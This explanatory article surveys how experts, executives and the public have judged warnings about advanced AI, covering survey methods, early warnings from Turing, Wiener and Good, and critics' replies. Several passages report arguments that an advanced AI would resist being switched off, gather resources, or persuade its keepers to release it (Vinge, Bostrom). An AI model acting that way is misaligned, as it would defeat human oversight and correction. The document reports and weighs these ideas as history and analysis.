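# How the public and business leaders have judged warnings about advanced AI, and why forecasts of rapid progress were called science fiction

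## What is being claimed about advanced AI, and how is opinion about it measured?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to computer systems that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. For decades a minority of AI researchers have warned that such systems might arrive soon and that people might then struggle to control them. Many of their colleagues, along with journalists and executives, called this science fiction. The dispute is over how quickly AI will improve and whether the result will be dangerous, and people often confuse these two questions. Pollsters have put both to experts, executives and the public, but the results are easy to misread without some knowledge of the terms and methods used.

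### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can, but more precise definitions differ. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes this description and also cites press reports of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI reaches AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead used the abilities of a well-educated adult as the standard.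 They divided those abilities into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted human psychological tests to score AI systems on each. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored 57% overall, and the team found that models of that time were especially weak in long-term memory. A system could plausibly meet the profit threshold and still fail the psychological tests, so a forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses.

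Survey researchers mostly use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined it for a questionnaire to experts, published in 2016 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They avoided "AGI" and "singularity" because those terms would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. They defined HLMI as a machine intelligence that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", though one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding roles in which being human matters in itself, such as jury service. They also told respondents to "think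 feasibility, not adoption". Katja Grace has led these surveys for the research group AI Impacts since 2016, and her team had already described its definition as the more demanding one in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by this effect, and *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) points out that it carries no broad assumptions about which traits the machines must have. The comparison is demanding because even electricity and the internal combustion engine do not appear to have changed measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

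An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grace's team asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that she cannot tell from the answers how much of the probability is for extinction itself.

### Capability forecasts and risk claims

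A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Many refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems and compare them over time. An example is "AI will score above 90% on this mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026", which anyone can check when the date comes.

Older forecasts can be compared with the recent progress that Benjamin Todd (2026) describes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By April 2026, the best systems could complete software tasks that take a human expert three hours, succeeding four times out of five. By July, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion. In September, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, although formal validation could take several years.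 By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems and reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics questions. Large effects on employment and total economic output had not appeared.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still have timelines decades apart if only one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards HLMI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued for a timeline of several decades.

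Some forecasts disagree about dates because they refer to different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three such events in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, widely used products include it. Finally, its effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months.

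A risk claim is a claim that advanced AI could cause a specific kind of harm, such as a flood of false information, worse inequality or human extinction. It may or may not include a probability. A person can accept a capability forecast and reject a risk claim, or the opposite.

| | Advanced AI is dangerous | Advanced AI is not especially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| AI will advance quickly | "Machines will soon match us at most work, and we don't know how to control them." | "Machines will soon match us at most work, and we will keep them under control." |
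| AI will advance slowly | "Human-level AI is decades away, but it could be disastrous when it comes." | "AI is too crude to do serious harm, and it will stay that way for a long time." |

Real people give similar reasons. A 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers Americans who rejected it. Some wrote that people would keep AI under control. Others thought AI was not a threat yet but might become one, and a few thought it was too unsophisticated to cause any harm.

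Evidence of fast progress weakens some of these reasons more than others. Once AI systems solve research problems in mathematics, it is harder to argue that they are too crude to do harm. But this does not settle whether people will keep control of them, which depends on how the systems behave, who uses them and how well the safeguards work. Slow progress towards AGI would not make AI safe either. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system well short of general intelligence might still pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion.

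### Whose opinion?

Headlines about what "experts" or "people" think of AI can refer to any of five groups. AI researchers know the technology best, but Grace and colleagues caution that their expertise may not include skill in forecasting. Other forecasters include superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly in geopolitics, and users of public forecasting sites such as Metaculus. AI company heads can see their own systems before release, and they gain when investors and customers believe in rapid progress. Other business leaders mostly buy AI or compete with firms that do, so their opinions may be informed or may be no better than those of the fifth group, the general public.

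The general public may not mean the same thing by AI as researchers do. The polling company Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, as Lau and Nugroho describe in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. When asked what AI meant, participants generally talked about chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup decided to name common uses and familiar products instead.

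Comparisons between groups are most reliable when everyone answers the same question. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public all estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. The accuracy of each group's forecasts so far is a separate question from what the group believes.

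### Who answers a survey

A survey describes a population only if the people who answer resemble the people who don't. For a random sample, researchers choose whom to contact. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, for example, picks home addresses at random from a nearly complete postal list and writes to the people who live there. In a convenience sample, or opt-in sample, people volunteer, often by clicking on an advertisement that offers a reward.

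Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three random and three opt-in samples, each of about 5,000 American adults, who answered the same questionnaire in the summer of 2021. When checked against 28 figures from official sources on matters such as voting, health and work, the random samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who rush through for the money and say yes to everything. About 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no questions, against 1 or 2% of the random samples. These careless answers distort the results most when the true figure is small, because they can make a belief that almost nobody holds look like the view of a sizeable minority.

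Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that opt-in polls may match random samples on a simple question put to all adults, such as approval of the president. She adds that some random-sample election polls have been badly wrong because of poor weighting, the adjustment that gives under-represented groups more influence on the total.

A poll's published margin of error accounts for chance differences between the sample and the population, but not for errors caused by badly worded questions or by people refusing to take part. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is about 98/√*n* percentage points, or 2.7 points for 1,330 people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from a 2026 survey of 1,330 American adults, gives a margin of 3.5 points because weighting the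 responses makes the sample less precise. The Annenberg researchers estimate that weighting increased the variance by a factor of 1.68, which increases the margin by the square root of that factor, about 1.3.

The main worry with surveys of AI researchers is that many of those invited don't take part. In 2023, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. Researchers who fear AI might have been keener to reply, so the team mentioned only the future of AI progress in the invitation, not risk. The team also looked separately at respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer on extinction was the same as everyone else's. This makes it unlikely that the result came from worried researchers replying more often, though nobody can be sure what the majority who didn't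 reply think.

The website AI Digest, by contrast, recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people who expect advanced AI soon. Their answers can show how well such people forecast, but not the range of views across the field.

### What the numbers mean

The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order. Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is 5%, the mean (the ordinary average) is about 23% and the most common answer is 1%. A headline writer could honestly use any of the three. Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys* shows the same pattern in answers to a real question about extinction from AI, with the mean well above the median and the median far above the most common answer.

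To estimate timelines, Grace and colleagues collect three pairs of a year and a probability from each researcher, fit a smooth curve to each researcher's three points, and average the curves. The year they report for a 50% chance of HLMI is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may not be a year that any researcher named. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Different choices can give different dates from the same answers.

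Answers can also change with the wording of a question even when its substance stays the same, which is called a framing effect. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from 2005: 51% of respondents favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Pollsters detect such effects by giving each wording to a random half of the sample.

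Grace's team asked about HLMI in two ways. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The estimated date for an even chance of HLMI was twice as far away when the years were fixed. The gap between HLMI and "full automation of labor" was even larger. Respondents expected full automation, which the team defined as machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, about seventy years later than HLMI. This gap is hard to justify, since a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. The team doesn't know the cause. Perhaps respondents pictured workers actually being replaced, despite the instructions, or perhaps thinking first about surgeons and truck drivers made them more cautious.

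Estimates of small probabilities may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. The AI Impacts FAQ mentions an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace knows of no other study with this result and doubts that it undermines the researchers' answers, partly because respondents who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on the exact number.

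Salience is how readily people think of an issue without prompting. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of American respondents who were given a list of issues chose the economy as the one that had mattered most to their vote, but only 35% of those given no list named it. Pew usually places open-ended questions near the start of a questionnaire because earlier questions can suggest answers. One measure of AI's salience is the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The Existential Risk Observatory used another in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. It asked respondents to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who mentioned AI, robots or computers as aware. The 24% figure comes from a convenience sample of 300 participants recruited through the online service Prolific.

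Questions about danger commonly take three forms. "Could AI cause human extinction?" is about possibility, and a person who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully say yes. "Will AI cause human extinction?" calls for a forecast, and the same person should say no. "Are you concerned about it?" is about a feeling, which depends on how likely the event seems, how bad it would be and what else the person has to worry about. Someone might sensibly be concerned about a 1% chance, while someone with more immediate worries, such as paying the rent, might not be concerned about a 20% chance.

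Feelings about AI also do not fit a forced choice very well. When Gallup tried asking whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried", one Indian participant answered 70% hopeful and 30% worried, and a British participant was calm about their own prospects but uneasy for people starting their careers. Gallup dropped the choice and asked about each feeling separately. A rise in concern from one year to the next may mean that more people expect a catastrophe, or only that more people are thinking about AI. The rise itself is hard to trust unless the pollster kept the wording and order of the questions the same.

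## Who gave the early warnings about advanced AI, and who listened?

Most of the well-known warnings before 2023 came from mathematicians and computer scientists. Some gave a date for advanced AI, some described a danger, and a few did both. Newspapers reported many of them, often inaccurately.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, warned about thinking machines in two radio talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he asked the audience of a BBC discussion programme to suppose that such machines were possible. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a BBC lecture of 15 May, he said that if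 the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Few people seem to have taken up the warning, and the first talk did not appear in an academic journal until 1996.

Norbert Wiener reached more people. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The New York Times asked him in 1949 for an essay on the machine age but turned down two drafts, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. A decade later he gave a lecture on the subject in Chicago, and the journal Science published a version in May 1960.

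Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, based his argument on an existing IBM computer that played checkers (draughts). It scored each move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed past games and changed the weights to match those that had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the designers of learning machines would lose track of how the machines reached their decisions.

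Wiener saw two dangers in this. Machines act faster than people can follow, so their operators may not know that something is wrong until it is too late to switch them off. Machines also pursue the goal people give them, which may not be the goal people had in mind. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making six months' worth of bottles that nobody wanted. A machine trained on war games could pursue a win on points even if it meant losing the country. He wrote that people should therefore be sure that the purpose they put into a machine "is the purpose which we really desire". He gave no date. Some friends expected master-level chess programs in 10 to 25 years, but he was not a chess expert and declined to make a prediction.

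Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers, replied in Science that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's rules.

Samuel and Wiener both thought that a machine does what its instructions imply, which reassured Samuel and worried Wiener. The bottle factory in Wiener's example has no will of its own, but it ruins its owner by following its instructions. Samuel's reply answers the fear that machines will rebel, but it does little to answer the fear that they will obey a careless instruction. His phrase "subsidiary intentions" even leaves room for behaviour that the programmer did not foresee.

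Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He admitted that computers had overcome many of the limits that had kept Wiener calm in 1952, but he thought Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified. That was a reasonable view in 1981, since computers had brought large benefits and no catastrophe.

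Newspapers of the time made the exchange sound like a quarrel over whether robots would rule. Freethink reproduces a clipping about Wiener headed "Machines That Think Held Evil", though Wiener had not called the machines evil. It also reproduces a 1960 clipping in which IBM experts promise that electronic brains are no threat to "man's world".

The business press also took up the question. In Fortune magazine, Burck (1964) began *Will the computer outwit man?* with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, then presented Samuel as a moderate. Samuel thought that building a reasonable copy of the human brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck's "optimistic extremists" included Herbert Simon, who still expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967, and Marvin Minsky, who thought computers would be smarter than people in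 many ways within thirty years. Neither sounded alarmed. At that time, enthusiasts made the boldest forecasts of what computers would be able to do. The man who made the best-known claim about risk would not name a date.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, joined the two kinds of claim. He had been giving talks on the subject since 1962. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965, set out an argument that later warnings have relied on ever since:

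1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

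The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption. If each redesign brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain can never exceed twice the first gain. An explosion requires the gains to stay large or come faster and faster, and Good did not show that they would.

The risk claim is in the proviso at the end, which people who quote the passage often leave out. The quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before it, while a longer extract on the e-book site Bookmate includes it. Without the proviso, the argument sounds like simple good news, and Good was hopeful at first. He opened by writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also remarked that people rarely made his point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. James Barrat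 reports in his book *Our Final Invention* that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, lists this forecast as wrong on its page *I. J. Good*. The missed date does not refute his argument, which is about what would happen after such a machine existed.

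### From Vinge to the 2009 panel

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, took Good's argument further in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He used the word "singularity" for the point at which machines or enhanced humans exceed ordinary human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that confining the machine would not work for long. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to its release. Vinge's readers were mostly futurists and science-fiction fans.

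Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a much larger audience in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the magazine Wired. He expected computers to be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. His main worry was that an engineered organism, a tiny machine or an intelligent robot might copy itself, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. A small group might also be able to make one without a large factory or rare materials. Joy proposed giving up some kinds of research altogether. The article was widely discussed, but few scientists accepted this remedy. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, replied that Joy had described the machines but left out the society that would respond to them. Joy's name was still shorthand for concern about AI in January 2015, when Bill Gates, the co-founder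 of Microsoft, put himself in "the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" in an interview quoted in the forum post *Bill Gates*. Gates nevertheless rejected any call to stop or slow research.

The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), looked into such concerns in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then its president, set up a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, and they set no date for either. They recommended more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. But David McAllester, who led the panel's discussions of long-term control, thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves and called this "an incredibly dangerous scenario", according to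 *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. The New York Times headed its report on the panel "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which was true of some members but did not reflect the group's conclusions well.

### Bostrom, Hawking and the open letter

*Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was one of two publications that made the subject famous in 2014. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If it improved fast enough, people might have only one chance to get its goals right. Bostrom warned of this risk without committing to a date, and according to Slate Star Codex, he expected human-level AI to take significantly longer than the researchers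 in his own survey did. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

In a newspaper article, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, warned that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. They compared the situation to a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply "call us when you get here", they wrote, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI. The few decades were part of the comparison, not a forecast of when AI would arrive.

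The Independent's headline for *Stephen Hawking* named only Hawking and linked the warning to *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose mind is uploaded to a computer. People who read only the headline would not have known that an AI professor had co-written the warning. The blogger Wei relayed the argument in *We should take Skynet seriously*, a title that refers to the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

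In January 2015, about 70 researchers met privately in Puerto Rico. The hosts were the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the meeting, according to CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre. An open letter followed, titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories praised recent progress, suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and asked for research on "avoiding potential pitfalls". Their main request was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They gave no date and made almost no claims about risk, although a longer accompanying document had a section on superintelligence.

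Many journalists reported something far more frightening than the open letter itself. Michael Littman, an AI professor at Brown University, collected headlines such as "Artificial Intelligence Experts Pledge to Protect Humanity from Machines". In *Rise of the Machines* (2015), he objected that a world in which machines enslave or destroy people was "purely science fiction". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticised the technology site CNET and the BBC in particular because neither had interviewed anyone who had worked on the letter. Selman, who had helped to write the letter, told the magazine that it was partly meant to calm the public. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

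The magazine's own account, by contrast, understated the institute's interest in superintelligence. Soon after it appeared, Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the writer added a note admitting the error.

Pictures added to the confusion. Fortune illustrated Sherman's (2015) article, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, with Atlas, a human-shaped robot, although most of the warnings from Good onwards were about intelligence, which does not require a body.

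### Were only outsiders worried?

By then the press often told a second story, in which the people worried about AI were famous but knew little about it. TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) begins by calling Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, "yet another tech pioneer with no connection to artificial intelligence". Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) gave the fullest version. The magazine consulted Dileep George and Scott Phoenix of the company Vicarious, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and reported that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence creeping up on them.

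All four had just signed the open letter, as had the president of AAAI, all three founders of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The first four signatories listed are AI researchers, while Musk and Hawking appear much further down.

But the letter was so mild that people could sign it without being afraid of AI. Horvitz was the third to sign, and The Week's *Bill Gates* quotes him as saying of a loss of control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen". LeCun also signed, though he considered the singularity so distant that "we can write science fiction about it". In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio said that people in his field worried instead about "fear-mongering". He feared that it would drive away students and investors, and that someone who believed the claims might attack researchers.

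Researchers' own statements are better evidence. Slate Star Codex lists ten living AI researchers with strong reputations, along with Turing and Good. Russell had written of "species-ending problems" if machines with the wrong goals became more capable than people. Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Shane Legg of DeepMind expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that.

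Alexander's list is less useful as a count of worried people, because he included anyone with strong views on a near-term singularity "and/or" extreme risk. Some people expected rapid progress without fearing it. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Russell, Sutton, Legg and McAllester still show that the worriers were not all outsiders, but they do not show how common the worry was. Most AI researchers may well have been as relaxed as Popular Science reported.

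Alexander thought the two camps agreed on more than they realised. Sceptics such as LeCun and Horvitz supported some early work on safety, and most of the worried researchers did not want to ban AI research. The camps disagreed largely about urgency, though Littman went further and called the danger "purely science fiction".

### What the warnings achieved

The warnings led to research groups before they led to wide public concern. In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors could name only a few small non-profit institutes doing serious work on the problem. The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was founded in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. CSER and the Future of Life Institute were more recent. Musk's $10 million was therefore a large sum for the field, and the Future of Life Institute distributed it to researchers as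 grants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts signed the open letter as a researcher at the Berkeley institute.

The warnings also influenced people who founded some of the companies that have done most to bring advanced AI closer. Legg wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Superintelligence* before he helped to found DeepMind. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and praised Bostrom's book. That December he, Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion. The psychologist Love (2016) described it as an attempt to stop "an evil Artificial Intelligence" from ending humanity, and wondered whether science fiction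 and industry hype had distorted people's judgement. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) repeated Wiener's warning about giving machines badly chosen goals and proposed that machines should remain uncertain about what people want. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast of AI progress on LessWrong, a forum where most readers already took the subject seriously.

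## What reasons did critics give for calling rapid progress science fiction?

Critics of the warnings could point to a long record of failed forecasts. They also had arguments about how AI works, what goals machines would have and which problems deserved attention. Progress since then is strong evidence against the claim that human-level AI was centuries away, but much weaker evidence against the claim that capable machines need not be dangerous.

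### The failed forecasts of the 1950s to 1970s

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture, written with his colleague Allen Newell, on computers that solve problems by rules of thumb. It came out in print the next year, and Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reproduces long extracts. Simon predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
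- a computer would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

He had some grounds for this, since programs could already find proofs of theorems, play a fair game of checkers and design small electric motors. But the computer chess champion did not arrive until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the lecture in 1958. He thought it "irresponsible" to write of machines that think, learn and create without carefully defining those words.

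Simon still defended the predictions in his 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again. Computers have since proved important new theorems too, so he was right about what was possible but wrong that it would happen within ten years.

In 1960 Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because Simon added that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. That is a weak defence, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do all of them.

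The most quoted forecast of the period is probably not genuine. Darrach (1970), in the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Darrach described feeling "taken in by a clever piece of science fiction", then reported that other researchers thought 15 years more likely. Minsky denied the quotation at once and later said that Darrach had made it up. Muehlhauser finds the article unreliable in general. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that the robot Shakey, which could barely manage a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", so critics could show that he was too optimistic without the Life quotation.

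By then some funders were losing patience. The American government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical review in 1966. Money for neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems, almost disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of simple versions. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion.

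After two months of study, Lighthill wrote in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, the extremely fast growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. If each step offers ten choices, a search ten steps deep has ten billion paths, and a computer ten times as fast can search only one step deeper. Lighthill also wondered whether scientists built robots partly to satisfy a public taste that ran from *Frankenstein* to modern science fiction. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he advised readers to compare such predictions with the results of earlier ones.

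John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose, the study of problem solving itself. But he admitted that some colleagues had published predictions with dates, based on general theories of intelligence, and that "regrettably they were mistaken". He asked them to be more guarded in future.

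British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Elsewhere the decline was less uniform, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The phrase "AI winter" came from inside the field, where the researcher Drew McDermott warned colleagues in 1984 that inflated expectations might lead to one.

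In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks concluded that people who predicted when human-level AI would arrive were guessing. He cited an analysis of 95 such predictions made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and people tended to put the event 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction.

Muehlhauser is more cautious about such collections. About 70% of the 65 forecasts he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one blogger had interviewed. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists suggests the famous optimists were not typical. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50.

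The record is still a good reason to distrust confident dates, including distant ones. Brooks told readers not to worry for a few hundred years, but in the same article he called the time scale "a completely open question". Lighthill made a similar mistake when he described handwriting recognition, which computers now do routinely, as "completely out of reach".

### Too distant to work on

Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the critics' best-known comparison. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, with people dying as a result, but said that nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds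 or thousands of years, which was too far away for him to know how to work on the problem.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar argument. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as comparing the question of how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet by then, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. This is a serious argument about research, since precautions designed for an imaginary machine may not suit the real one.

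In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replied to Ng that the right time to start also depends on how long the work will take. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. Russell also thought Ng's Mars comparison was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggested comparing AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

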